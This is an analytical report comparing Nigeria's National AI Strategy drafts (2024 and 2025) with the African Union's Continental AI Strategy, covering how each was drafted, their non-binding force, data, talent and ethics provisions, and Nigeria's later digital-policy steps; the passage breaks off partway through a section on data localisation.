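# Nigeria's National AI Strategy and the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

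## How the two strategies were made and what force they have

The African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 African states, has had a common policy on artificial intelligence (AI) since July 2024. This policy, the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (the Continental Strategy), covers 2025 to 2030 and has five focus areas and fifteen areas of action. In it, the AU asks every member state to write a national AI strategy. Nigeria had already started on one. Its Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released a draft, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (the 2024 draft), in August 2024. A fuller version, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (the 2025 text) by the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), followed on 19 September 2025. It sets economic, social and technological goals for 2025 to 2029 and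 groups the work under five pillars.

The two strategies were written in parallel, mostly by different people. The AU adopted its strategy in July and Nigeria's draft followed in August, but the draft was not a response to the continental plan, since Nigeria's experts had met to write it three months before the AU's adoption. Neither strategy is law, so a legal duty cannot explain any agreement between them.

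### The bodies on each side

The African Union Commission, the AU's permanent secretariat in Addis Ababa, is responsible for drafting. The Specialised Technical Committee on Communication and ICT, made up of ministers responsible for communications and technology, examines drafts in its field and sends them to the Executive Council. The Council, where foreign ministers usually represent the member states, then decides whether to adopt them. This sequence explains a confusion over dates.

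The Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy (the ministry), under the minister Bosun Tijani, leads the work in Nigeria. The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA) carries out the ministry's IT policy. NITDA houses the National Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (NCAIR), which the government founded in November 2020. *Nigeria's AI Governance Approach* (Buza and Taha, 2026) describes NCAIR as the government's designated body for AI research, training and governance. The last page of the 2024 draft gives NCAIR as the contact for readers' feedback.

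### Two texts drafted side by side

The AU's process began first, in 2019, when the ministers' committee met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked member states to form a working group on AI to study a common African position, a continent-wide training framework and a think tank. Few decisions followed until November 2023, when the committee met in Addis Ababa and approved a "conceptual framework" for a strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework at its 44th session and told the Commission to speed up work on the strategy itself. According to the drafting history in the Continental Strategy, the council adopted the strategy at its next session.

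Nigeria's process began in 2023 with a white paper in which the ministry announced that it would seek out leading AI researchers of Nigerian descent around the world. The ministry then held a "co-creation" workshop from 15 to 18 April 2024. According to NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026), an official account of the strategy's first two years, about 120 experts attended. In plenary and breakout sessions, they worked out a vision, measurable goals, governance structures and a roadmap. The publication's descriptions of the experts differ slightly. In the preface, Olubayo Adekanmbi, head of the training and research organisation Data Science Nigeria, describes them as Nigerians from the country and the diaspora, while Tijani, a page earlier, describes them as Nigerian and international.

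That same month the AU Commission held its own online consultations on the benefits of AI, its risks and ethics, African capabilities, and cooperation. A draft for validation followed in May. The ministers' committee met online in an extraordinary session from 11 to 13 June and unanimously endorsed the strategy. More than 130 ministers and experts attended.

The AU's Executive Council adopted the strategy at its 45th ordinary session in Accra, Ghana, on 18 and 19 July 2024. Some accounts give a June date because of that earlier meeting, where the ministers only recommended the strategy. The African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the Commission's press release of 13 June, uses "adopt" in its title. In the body of the release, the ministers only "endorsed" the strategy, and the Commission expected to submit it to the Executive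 Council in July "for consideration and adoption".

Every access date for a web source in the bibliography of Nigeria's 2024 draft is 12 or 13 June 2024, the last two days of the AU ministers' meeting. Someone may have compiled the references in those two days. The adopted Continental Strategy did not yet exist, and the AU put it on its website only on 9 August, as the Nigerian business news site Nairametrics reported. The ministry released its draft in the same month. The drafters could have seen an earlier AU version, but none of their 72 references is to one. The only AU publication they cite is a 2021 report on AI and development from AUDA-NEPAD, the AU's development agency.

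The AU's drafters drew on that report too. Both teams also used the consultancy PwC's 2017 estimate of what AI could add to the world economy, Oxford Insights' ranking of countries by AI readiness, and the readiness assessment of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. So shared sources explain the similarities between the two texts at least as well as influence in either direction.

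The 2025 text is different, because its drafters had plenty of time to read the AU's strategy. Public comment, expert reviews and online sessions continued until January 2025, according to the OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), an entry that Nigeria's own contact point supplied for the organisation's database of AI policies. On 15 April 2025 Tijani announced the strategy's launch in Lagos. Ozibo (2025), in *Nigeria launches National AI Strategy to drive AI development and productivity*, reported that he did so at the unveiling of the Nigerian Artificial Intelligence Collective, a network of practitioners meant to help carry out the strategy.

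Nigeria launched its strategy in April 2025, five months before the final text came out. The Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy released National Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, says the ministry published the strategy on 19 September 2025 as a "living document". Its structure was probably settled by April, since Yinka David-West, dean of Lagos Business School, told the launch audience that it had five pillars and 34 initiatives, and Buza and Taha count 34 implementation strategies in the September version.

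The bibliography also changed little in that time. Entries 30 to 72 in the 2025 text are the same works in the same order as in the draft, still with June 2024 access dates, and the only entry after them is a data-governance framework from a private network called AIGN. This is weak evidence of what the drafters read, since people don't cite everything they read. But the drafters evidently did not overhaul their sources in the year after the AU adopted its strategy.

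### Who wrote them

Officials produced the AU's strategy. The Commission's department for infrastructure and energy led the work under Commissioner Amani Abou-Zeid, and Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy officer, oversaw coordination of the technical team. The Commission thanks colleagues from its other departments, AUDA-NEPAD, the African human rights commission, the African Development Bank, eleven members of the AU's working group on AI, and officials of five regional blocs in the acknowledgements, but names no technology company there.

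The African Union Commission thanks UNESCO for technical support, lists several of its staff as contributors, and counts it among the members of the task force that guided the drafting. UNESCO's member states had adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, so the agency already had a set of principles and a method for assessing whether a country was ready to apply them. The Commission, not UNESCO, developed the continental strategy, and the AU's member states decided on it.

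The Continental Strategy does not show whether any Nigerian helped to write it. Its acknowledgements name no Nigerian ministry, agency or university. They do not give contributors' nationalities, so the AU officials or working group members may include a Nigerian. One named contributor, Marie Nde Sene, came from ECOWAS, the West African bloc to which Nigeria belongs. The Commission also thanks unnamed experts from member states. Nigeria had a formal say through its seats on the ministers' committee and the Executive Council, as every member did, but the document contains no evidence that Nigeria shaped the wording.

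The Nigerian list is longer and very different in kind. In the 2024 draft, the ministry singles out Lagos Business School, Data Science Nigeria, NITDA, the telecoms regulator NCC and the state-owned network company Galaxy Backbone. The 2025 text lists contributors in 151 numbered entries, though Adekanmbi appears twice. The list ends with separate credits to Tijani for "conceptualisation" and to Olubunmi Ajala, the head of NCAIR, for "modelling". Nigerian universities, banks, start-ups and broadcasters make up much of the list. Huawei, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google account for 22 entries, seven of them from Huawei.

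Several contributors worked for African institutions outside Nigeria:

- in Rwanda, the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which supports the government's use of AI;
- in South Africa, Tshwane University of Technology, North-West University and the universities of Johannesburg and KwaZulu-Natal;
- in Kenya, the technology company Qhala;
- in Ghana, the Catholic University of Ghana.

Readers cannot tell from the list of contributors what each person contributed. The ministry had set out to recruit Nigerian researchers abroad, and the lecturer at a South African university may be one of them. The inclusion of Joris Cyizere of the Rwandan centre is more interesting, because his institution works on AI policy for a government that had published its own AI policy in 2023.

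Nigeria's list of contributors includes neither ECOWAS nor any AU organ, and the AU's list includes no Nigerian body. UNESCO is the only organisation on both lists, with four entries on Nigeria's. If ideas reached both texts through a single channel, UNESCO is the best candidate.

### What force they have

The Continental Strategy is an AU policy document, so states do not ratify it, and a government that ignores it breaks no obligation. An AU treaty, by contrast, binds the states that ratify it. In November 2025, for example, Nigeria ratified the Digital Trade Protocol of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), which sets common rules for digital trade. Under section 12 of Nigeria's constitution, a ratified treaty has the force of law in Nigeria only once the National Assembly, the federal parliament, enacts it.

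The AU asks member states to "domesticate" its strategy, which means turning the continental policy into national policy or law. In the foreword, Abou-Zeid urges governments to do this faster. The chapter on implementation gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domestication, which they are to carry out by developing and implementing national AI strategies. This requirement is undemanding, at least on paper. Nigeria meets the first half by having published a strategy, whether or not that strategy drew on the AU's.

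The AU timetable has countries develop national strategies in 2025 and 2026, followed by a review in 2027 and the start of core projects in 2028. Nigeria's 2025 text came more than a year before the end of the first phase. The AU plans to track progress with a readiness index and an online dashboard, while member states are to evaluate how far they have carried out their own strategies. The AU offers technical help suited to each country's electricity supply, connectivity, skills and data laws, but it has no sanctions to apply.

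Nigeria's strategy is also non-binding, and the country had no AI-specific law, according to Buza and Taha, who used information up to July 2026. The legal duties of companies that use AI in Nigeria come chiefly from general statutes such as the Data Protection Act of 2023. The strategy comes from the executive, and apparently from only one ministry. The Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy announced approval* records that on 4 February 2025 the ministry announced that the Federal Executive Council, Nigeria's cabinet, had approved a National AI Trust of experts. No similar announcement of cabinet approval for the strategy itself has come to light.

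In March 2026, *Tijani* (Emenike, 2026), an article in the Nigerian outlet Techeconomy, reported that the strategy was ready for rollout and that "final approval" from the National Assembly was expected within weeks. The article's quotation from Tijani, who was speaking at a conference on crisis management in Lagos, is narrower: "It is no longer a draft; it is a fully developed strategy." The part about the National Assembly is in the reporter's own words. It is puzzling because the ministry had published the finished text six months earlier, and a ministry does not need a vote in parliament to publish a strategy.

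No later report of a submission or a vote has turned up. In April 2026 Tijani wrote the opening message for NCAIR's two-year account, where he called the strategy a "living framework" and did not mention the National Assembly. The entry that Nigeria's contact point gave the OECD that month presents the strategy as published, not as awaiting approval. The strongest evidence is the survey by Buza and Taha, which covers the AI business before the National Assembly bill by bill, with numbers and dates, and lists nothing on approving the strategy. A vote could have gone unmentioned in all three sources, but that seems unlikely.

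My best guess would be a mix-up with a bill, and the timing fits.

APA News reported that NITDA's director general, Kashifu Abdullahi, expected the National Assembly to pass the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill in March 2026, the month of Tijani's speech. The bill would give regulators powers over data, algorithms and digital platforms, the kind of "legal and regulatory backing" that Emenike attributes to the strategy. Nobody has confirmed the mix-up, and Tijani may have had a separate plan that he later dropped.

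The bill was also late. It passed its first reading in both chambers in July 2024, but two years later the headline of THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026) still put it weeks away. In September 2026, Glory Chidera Madueke wrote in allAfrica's *Nigeria Is Building an AI Economy* (2026) that Nigeria had yet to put together the policies needed to regulate AI. A National Assembly resolution approving the strategy would have added political weight, but only an Act could have created duties that a court would enforce.

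## What the two texts say about sovereignty, data, talent and ethics

The two strategies cover many of the same topics. The African Union's focus areas and action areas correspond roughly to Nigeria's five pillars, as follows.

| AU focus area | AU action areas | Closest part of Nigeria's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Harnessing AI's benefits | Public sector; priority sectors such as farming and health; private sector; start-ups | Pillar 3, adoption across sectors; start-ups come under pillar 2 |
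| Building capabilities | Data and computing; information integrity and media literacy; skills; research | Pillar 1, infrastructure; pillar 2, AI ecosystem; parts of pillar 3 |
| Addressing risks | Governance and regulation; ethical principles; safety and security standards | Pillar 4, responsible and ethical AI; pillar 5, governance |
| Stimulating investment | Public and private investment | No pillar; tax breaks in pillar 1 and a research fund in pillar 3 |
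| Fostering cooperation | Cooperation within Africa; global AI governance; partnerships outside Africa | No pillar; international partnerships in pillar 2 |

The biggest gap is in the last row. Nigeria's cooperation measures mostly concern "global" research institutions and companies, and none is specifically for other African countries. The AU strategy's executive summary lists five focus areas, but its main text lists six because it counts governance separately.

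Nigeria kept the structure of its 2024 draft in the 2025 text. The OECD entry describes the same three goals and five pillars, and the same plans for computing centres, an ethics group and a regulator. The draft has 32 numbered measures and the 2025 text has 34. The draft is a good guide to what Nigeria settled on, though the wording of individual measures may have changed.

### Sovereignty

AI sovereignty is a country's or region's control over the data, computing power, models and rules that its use of AI depends on. Much of the first pillar of the 2024 draft is about sovereignty, though the draft never uses the word. The government would set up national centres for high-performance computing, which is needed to train large AI models, and open them to researchers, start-ups and businesses. It would also support AI software and hardware, including specialised chips, "with a preference for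 domestically produced solutions". The stated aim is to depend less on foreign technology.

Domestic chips are the least plausible part of this proposal. Nigeria's National AI Strategy itself reports only six data centres in the country, describes the power supply as unreliable, and puts research and development spending at about 0.2% of GDP, against a world average of 2.2%. A preference for Nigerian software would be much easier to carry out.

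The AU wants sovereignty for the continent as a whole. It argues that AI in Africa should depend mainly on investment by African governments and companies "to ensure sovereign AI capabilities". Few African countries have powerful computers in their universities and research institutes, so the AU proposes, in part, to share computing power. Even so, the AU plans to raise money and technical help from outside Africa, and Nigeria plans a formal alliance with leading foreign AI companies.

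National computing centres are compatible with the AU's plan, which also calls for member states to build up their own capabilities. A Nigerian centre could also serve researchers in Benin or Niger, which Nigeria's draft neither provides for nor prohibits.

Nigeria's preference for domestic products is harder to reconcile with the AU strategy. One of the AU's guiding principles is "Local First", meaning African solutions to African problems. The AU also wants governments to harmonise their rules on market access and tax, so that a product designed in one African country can sell in many. Under Nigeria's wording, software from Ghana would count as foreign, just like software from California. The conflict is small so far, because Nigeria's strategy sets no quota or purchasing rule. Nigeria could remove the conflict by extending the preference to suppliers from the rest of Africa.

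The AU does not treat ambitions like Nigeria's wish to be "the leader of AI in Africa" as a problem, though they may sound like a challenge to continental cooperation. In an annex, its strategy reports without objection that Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI lab. Elsewhere, the strategy says it is important for countries "to collaborate and compete".

### Data

The 2024 draft has two main measures on data: adopting "globally recognised" quality standards across sectors, and an Open Data Initiative through which government bodies and companies would make more data available for AI. Both respond to problems that the draft describes in some detail, namely that many Nigerian datasets are inaccurate or incomplete and that organisations keep them in incompatible formats.

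The AU identifies similar problems and adds a shortage of places to store and process data. Africa had about 15% of the world's people in 2023 but only 1.8% of its larger data centres, and the existing centres met about a tenth of African demand. The AU recommends regional data pools, for example on climate change, and a regional instrument to guide data transfers between countries.

Nigeria's draft does not mention regional data pools, and it mentions cross-border transfers only as a subject that the Data Protection Act of 2023 covers. This gap need not lead to a conflict with the African Union's strategy. Common quality standards would make Nigerian data easier to combine with other countries' data, whatever the reason for adopting them.

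Data localisation, a legal duty to store certain data inside the country, could cause a real conflict. The draft contains no such duty, but a separate Senate bill that Buza and Taha describe would require companies to store Nigerian users' data in Nigeria.

The AU's position on data localisation is also unclear. The Continental AI Strategy asks countries to "address issues of localisation" in their data policies but does not recommend for or against it. Elsewhere it says that researchers struggle to use computing resources abroad because of "the lack of adequate bandwidth and data sovereignty regulations", which could mean either that such regulations are missing or that they are an obstacle. A government could cite the text to support a policy for or against localisation.

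On privacy, the AU's strategy is more carefully worded than Nigeria's. Its recommendation on sharing data for AI covers "non-personal data". Nigeria's strategy puts no such limit on the Open Data Initiative, so it is unclear whether anonymised hospital records, for example, would be included. Presumably the Data Protection Act is meant to cover this, and the strategy lists data governance in line with the Act among its intended outcomes. But it also suggests surveying citizens' attitudes to privacy "before embarking on policy development", which is odd because the Act had come into force a year earlier.

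The AU names the lack of data in African languages as a barrier to AI and calls for investment in software that can process them. Surprisingly, none of the 32 measures in Nigeria's draft is about languages, although its map of the country's AI scene includes HausaNLP, a group working on Hausa.

### Talent

Nigeria's most ambitious numerical target, set out in a box on young people in the 2024 draft, is to give AI-related skills to at least 70% of the workforce aged 16 to 35, half of them women, and thereby cut unemployment by five percentage points. The OECD entry shows that the 2025 text kept both figures.

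Nigeria's National AI Strategy puts the country's population at over 200 million, with about 70% under 30 and 42% under 15, which leaves at least 56 million people aged 15 to 29. Even if only half of them count as part of the workforce, the 70% target would cover nearly 20 million people. That is more than six times the number the government plans to train in all technical skills through its Three Million Technical Talent programme.

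The strategy does not define "AI-related skills," and its training goal depends heavily on the definition. Nearly 20 million people could perhaps learn to use a chatbot at work, but training that many to build AI systems is not feasible. The link to unemployment is even weaker, because training creates few jobs by itself and the strategy warns elsewhere that AI could destroy some. Its closest equivalent to a jobs forecast is an estimate that 28 million jobs in Nigeria will need digital skills by 2030, a much broader category than AI-related skills.

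The AU sets no numerical target for skills, but it covers more kinds of people than Nigeria does, including school dropouts, judges, journalists and members of parliament. Above all, it asks governments to "attract and retain AI talents within Africa". This seems to clash with Nigeria's hope of becoming "a net exporter of tech talent".

Nigeria's aim of exporting talent may conflict with the AU's strategy, depending on whether the workers leave the country. Programmers who work remotely from Lagos for companies in London earn Nigeria money from abroad and stay in Africa, but if they move to London, Nigeria is doing what the AU asks governments to prevent. Nigeria's strategy does not specify which it means. It mentions exporting talent in its description of the Three Million Technical Talent programme, alongside the aim of creating digital jobs, so remote work is the more natural reading.

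Nigeria's National AI Strategy lists emigration, which it calls "brain drain", among the threats to Nigerian AI. It cites a report that 474 Nigerian technology workers moved to Britain on one type of visa between 2014 and 2021. One of its intended outcomes is more highly skilled AI professionals working in Nigeria within five years.

The aims are compatible, but Nigeria's measures do little to advance the AU's. The draft's main programme on this, the Nigerian AI Talent Transfer Program, offers incentives to international experts who come to work in Nigeria. No measure is specifically meant to persuade Nigerian experts to stay. Research funding and better computing might help indirectly. Higher pay would too, but Nigeria's National AI Strategy does not discuss it.

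The two strategies also differ on where talent should stay. A Nigerian engineer who moves to Kigali is a loss to Nigeria but not to Africa, and the AU wants to make it easier for people with AI skills to move around the continent. If Nigeria's incentives drew engineers from Ghana or Cameroon, Nigeria would meet its own goal but leave its neighbours with fewer engineers. Neither strategy has a plan for sharing scarce experts, and this gap may matter more in practice than the phrase about exports.

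### Ethics, rights and security

The fourth pillar of Nigeria's 2024 draft proposes an ethics framework with three parts: a group of ethics experts from government, industry, universities and civil society, a set of national ethical principles, and a method for assessing AI projects before deployment. The pillar's other two measures are changes to the law and a study of how AI might worsen inequality and unemployment. The draft suggests ten principles. Most, such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, are common in other countries' documents, but "decoloniality" and "solidarity" are less common.

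The two texts are closer on values than their vocabulary suggests. Nigeria's National AI Strategy does not explain decoloniality, which in writing on technology generally means refusing to let new systems repeat the unequal relations of colonial rule. The AU does not use the word, but it raises the same concern when it warns that AI from outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty and that models built mainly in English threaten African cultures and languages. Solidarity is close to Ubuntu, a southern African idea that the AU describes as respect for the community over the individual.

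The AU's Continental AI Strategy starts from human rights, particularly the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. Nigeria's National AI Strategy mentions human rights in general terms but not the Charter. The omission is strange because the Charter has been part of Nigerian law since a 1983 Act of parliament.

The strategy draws practical guidance from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide with four functions: "govern" (decide who is responsible), "map" (identify the risks), "measure" (test for them) and "manage" (act on the results).

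Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly refuses loans to people from one region. A bank following the NIST framework would test the system for bias and try to correct it. A rights-based approach also gives the rejected customers a claim against the bank and a body to hear it. Nigeria could easily have both. The AU asks for independent bodies that enforce standards and provide "redress and remedy", as well as public registers of AI systems that explain how to complain. Nigeria's planned regulator would enforce ethical standards and mediate disputes, but the draft contains no complaints procedure for people harmed by an AI system.

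Enforcement is the weak point of Nigeria's National AI Strategy. It assigns the ethics group to give independent advice and oversee how companies develop AI, but gives the group no powers. It also calls for "National AI Ethical Principles" under one pillar and "National AI Principles" under another, without explaining how the two sets relate. A strategy cannot create legal powers, so that work could be left to later legislation. The strategy does propose legislative reforms, but its examples concern workers' rights and internet access.

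The AU also has an enforcement problem. It proposes a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build large AI systems with significant effects on African societies, but it has no means of making a company apply. Nigeria's regulator would also "adjudicate, review, and evaluate" uses of AI, so a Lagos company that wanted to train a large model might need approval from both. The AU does not explain what would happen if the two disagreed.

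The AU's strategy goes furthest beyond Nigeria's on children and armed conflict. It recommends that governments update their laws on child safety online and train the police to deal with AI-related abuse. It also proposes an expert group on AI, peace and security, partly because a system that wrongly predicts an attack could lead both sides to escalate. Nigeria's draft has no measure on children, although two in five Nigerians are under 15. It lists an "AI arms race" among its risks but has no measure on military AI. These omissions do not contradict the AU's strategy, and other ministries may be handling both subjects, but Nigeria's strategy alone would not put the AU's whole plan into effect there.

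### The empty implementation plan

The 2024 draft has a page titled "Implementation Plan" with four headings (governance and coordination, milestones and timelines, monitoring and evaluation, and funding) but no text under any of them. This is puzzling because the ministry had at least some of the material and did not publish it. According to an appendix, the working groups at the April 2024 workshop had drawn up a roadmap for each pillar, with timelines, performance indicators and the people responsible.

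It is not clear how much of the plan the 2025 text filled in. In the OECD entry, Nigeria's contact point answers "Yes" when asked whether a mechanism exists to monitor implementation, and adds that an evaluation is planned. This suggests that the ministry has filled in at least the third heading, though the entry does not describe the mechanism. Neither the entry nor Buza and Taha's survey gives a budget or a date for any individual measure. If the ministry had published a costed timetable, it would have been worth mentioning in both, so the 2025 text probably still contains little detail on funding and deadlines.

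The Continental AI Strategy gives the AU little basis for criticizing a government's compliance, because it would be difficult to show how closely any government had followed it. The strategy has phases but no budget, and it leaves the details to a five-year implementation plan that the Commission was to write later. Its few countable commitments include an annual conference on AI safety and two forums on financing.

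### References to the AU and the question of influence

Nigeria's National AI Strategy mentions the AU very little. The 2024 draft cites the AU's development agency for an estimate that AI could double Africa's rate of economic growth by 2035. A table of Nigeria's strengths lists membership of the AU and ECOWAS as a way to form partnerships with neighbouring countries and find a larger market. The only other reference is to the African Continental Free Trade Area, as a route to common standards and more customers. The draft's example of governments cooperating on AI within a region comes from the Nordic and Baltic countries, and its example of a partner for sharing knowledge is China. The AU's Continental AI Strategy mentions Nigeria about as briefly, once for having drafted a data strategy and once in a list of countries that had taken steps towards an AI policy.

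The AU's strategy did not yet exist when the drafters compiled their references, so its absence from the draft is less significant than its absence from the 2025 text would be. Buza and Taha name three international documents that the 2025 text explicitly refers to: UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, the NIST framework, and the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement on AI safety by 28 countries and the European Union. They discuss the Continental Strategy separately, as an African initiative in which Nigeria takes part. Their list may be incomplete, but the one new entry in NCAIR's 2025 bibliography is not an AU document either. If the 2025 text does mention the Continental Strategy, it probably does so only in passing.

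Drafters can borrow without citing, and some of the wording is very similar. The AU's vision is to make the continent "a key player in the global AI landscape", and one of Nigeria's objectives uses the same words for Nigeria. Both also say AI could double growth rates by 2035, though the AU credits the figure to the consultancy PwC.

These similarities are not good evidence of copying. Anyone writing an AI strategy might use a phrase like "key player in the global AI landscape". Much of the remaining overlap comes from UNESCO's work, which both strategies draw on. The AU summarises UNESCO's Recommendation as ten principles, and four of them (transparency, accountability, inclusion and non-discrimination) are also among the ten that Nigeria's strategy suggests.

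Material that could only have come from the AU would be better evidence of its influence on Nigeria's strategy. The obvious candidates are Ubuntu, regional data pools, the continental ethics board and Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development plan, which the Continental Strategy refers to throughout. Nigeria's 2024 draft includes none of these and ties AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals instead.

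The 2025 text is a fairer test of the AU's influence because it was finished after the AU's strategy came out. The OECD and Buza and Taha both describe this text, and nearly everything they mention was already in the draft. The two additional measures might be a response to the AU, but neither description identifies them.

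## What Nigeria has done since 2024, at home and in African Union policy

Nigeria has influenced Africa's digital trade rules more than Africa's AI policy. It helped to lead the AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol, but on AI it has mostly joined declarations alongside many other governments. At home, it has training programmes and new data centres, but the bodies meant to oversee AI do not yet exist.

### Nigeria's part in African digital policy

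The AU's heads of state adopted the Digital Trade Protocol in February 2024. A year later they made President Bola Tinubu a champion of it. Onanuga (2025), the president's adviser on information, announced in a State House statement of 17 February 2025 that Nigeria was now "AfCFTA Digital Trade Champion". Nigeria shares the role with Kenya and South Africa, according to The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *FG takes stock of Nigeria’s AfCFTA performance, affirms progress*.

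The same newspaper calls Nigeria the first country to ratify the protocol. The evidence is a cabinet announcement, which Digital Policy Alert's *Nigeria approved ratification of Protocol* dates to 6 November 2025. A ratification counts internationally once the AU receives the formal document, and it is unclear whether Nigeria has sent it.

The digital trade protocol takes full effect only after 22 ratifications, according to Biometric Update's *AU protocol on digital trade expected to boost DPI in Africa* (April 2026). It was presumably still short of that number in July, when Nigeria co-hosted a forum on the protocol in Lagos. The AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA DIGITAL TRADE FORUM CLOSES IN LAGOS WITH EIGHT CALLS TO ACTION* (2026) lists faster ratification first among its eight demands. Nigeria is well placed to press other countries to ratify because its trade minister, Jumoke Oduwole, chairs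 the council of AfCFTA trade ministers.

The most important AI document Nigeria has joined is the Africa Declaration on AI, which delegates signed at the Global AI Summit on Africa in April 2025. Buza and Taha list Nigeria among the participants. Signatories promise national AI policies "aligned with" the Continental Strategy. This is a closer tie to the AU strategy than anything known from Nigeria's own. The declaration also provides for an Africa AI Fund and an Africa AI Council.

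Nigeria has one of the 15 seats on that council, according to NCAIR. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments headquartered in Kigali, created the council, which is not an AU organ.

Several other AU documents apply to Nigeria simply because it is a member:

- the African Digital Compact, a common position on digital policy that the AU adopted in July 2024 and took into negotiations at the UN, with AI as one of its ten pillars;
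- the Data Policy Framework of 2022, which is guidance and needs no signature;
- a communiqué on AI that the AU's Peace and Security Council issued in April 2026, which affirms Africa's "sovereign right" to use AI for peace and development and calls for AI systems in African languages.

Nigeria has long held a seat on the Peace and Security Council, so it may have had more say in the communiqué than in the other two.

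The main gap in Nigeria's African commitments is the Malabo Convention, the AU's 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. It came into force in June 2023 after fifteen states, not including Nigeria, had ratified it. Buza and Taha do not mention the convention in their survey of Nigeria's African commitments, which suggests that Nigeria had not joined by July 2026. Nigeria loses little in practice by not joining because it has its own Data Protection Act, but its absence is odd for a country that champions common digital rules.

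Nigeria has also worked with its neighbours. In November 2025 it signed two agreements with Sierra Leone, one on digital public services, trade and AI in general, and the other on AI research, talent and "model localisation", which means adapting AI models to local languages and conditions. In January 2026 ECOWAS resolved to develop a regional framework for governing AI, covering algorithmic bias, job losses and false information. The 2024 draft had no cooperation measure specifically for African countries, so Nigeria's practice here is closer to the AU's strategy than the draft was.

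### Skills, money and language models

The Continental Strategy recommends that governments train people, attract investment and build AI for African languages. NCAIR's two-year account, published in April 2026, has figures on all three. In its preface, Adekanmbi warns that the list of achievements is "not intended to suggest direct causality", and Tijani makes the same point in his opening message. The warning is necessary because the government launched the Three Million Technical Talent programme, for example, in November 2023, five months before the workshop that drafted the national strategy.

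That programme has trained over 135,000 people, or 4.5% of its target. NCAIR says the programme is on course because another 1.8 million are "in the pipeline". Even if all of them finish, the total will be under two million. The courses also include software engineering and cybersecurity, so not all of the 135,000 learned about AI.

NCAIR's larger figure, 700,000, is less reliable. The preface describes these people as "reached" by AI skills initiatives, while the summary page calls them "AI-trained". Half of them are the 350,000 participants in a Microsoft programme that had issued about 43,000 certificates. Even if all 700,000 were trained, they would be under 4% of the nearly 20 million young workers that Nigeria's 70% target implies.

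NCAIR similarly describes the same $1.85 billion as "commitments" in one place and "total AI investment" in another. About $1.6 billion is for data centres and $270 million is venture capital. The infrastructure chapter gives amounts for three data centre projects, by Kasi Cloud ($250 million), the telecoms company MTN ($235 million) and the American company Equinix ($22 million). These total $507 million, less than a third of the data centre figure. Data centres also serve banks, phone companies and government offices, so counting all the data centre money as AI investment is generous.

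Still, the investment is progress on what the AU calls Africa's shortage of places to store and process data. MTN has finished the first phase of its data centre. Kasi Cloud's site has a planned capacity of 100 megawatts, and NCAIR calls it Nigeria's first AI data centre of that size.

Public programmes are much smaller. The government and the Gates Foundation back the AI Scaling Hub, a $7.5 million fund to help promising AI projects spread. NCAIR listed the hub as launched in April 2026, but the government inaugurated it only in June (Oluokun, 2026, *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation*).

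Nigeria's work on languages is its clearest example of doing something the AU asked for. NCAIR describes N-ATLAS as Africa's first government-backed multilingual language model, and reports over 6,000 hours of recorded Nigerian speech for training AI. Nigeria's 2024 draft strategy had no measure on languages, so any influence from the AU's strategy did not come through that draft.

### The National AI Trust and the AI bills

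The cabinet approved the National AI Trust in February 2025, though some press reports give June 2026 as its founding date. Tijani later named the banker Aigboje Aig-Imoukhuede as a first member, according to Blueprint's *FG appoints Aigboje Aig-Imoukhuede into National AI Trust*.

The ministry began to design the Nigeria AI Trust in June 2026, eighteen months after the cabinet approved it. Tijani set out his vision at a two-day meeting in London, which the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy's *Dr. ‘Bosun Tijani Unveils Nigeria’s AI Trust Vision at Warwick Business School* describes as one of three. The others followed in Lagos on 29 July and Abuja on 4 August. CcHUB, the Lagos innovation centre that leads the design work, reports in *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust* that participants discussed basic questions about how the Trust should be funded, who should choose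 its members and how it could survive a change of government. CcHUB still described the Trust as "being established".

Parliament has made little more progress on a regulator. Buza and Taha list three main AI bills:

| Bill | Introduced | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| HB 1810 | House, October 2024 | Combine four earlier proposals, including a National AI Regulatory Authority |
| SB 731 | Senate, February 2025 | Create a National AI Commission |
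| HB 2567 | House, October 2025 | Set rules for developing and using AI |

The full texts are not public, so they cannot be checked against the AU's recommendations. They also compete with the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, which would give the job to NITDA. According to Adaramola's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, NITDA could then audit companies, suspend AI systems that pose an imminent risk, and impose fines of up to 10 million naira (about $7,300) or 2% of a company's yearly revenue in Nigeria.

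NITDA is an agency of the ministry and also promotes the industry, so a separate commission would be closer to the independent enforcement that the AU wants. But the NITDA bill has the advantage of giving more powers to an existing agency, and the Trust's slow start suggests that a new one could take a long time to set up.

### A test case: where Nigerian data may go

Data localisation is the best test of whether Nigerian and African sovereignty are compatible, because the AU has a treaty text on it as well as a strategy. On 20 February 2025, three days after the State House statement on Nigeria's role as digital trade champion, the Senate received a bill that would restrict the movement of data. Digital Policy Alert's *Data localisation requirement in Nigerian Digital Sovereignty and Fair Data Compensation Bill* shows no further step.

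Adaramola explains that the bill, SB 722, would make foreign digital companies keep Nigerian users' data in Nigeria and would require NITDA's approval for all transfers abroad. Foreign companies using Nigerian data to train AI models would pay 2% of their Nigerian revenue into a national AI fund. Adaramola also points out a tension with the Data Protection Act, which allows transfers without prior approval if certain safeguards are in place.

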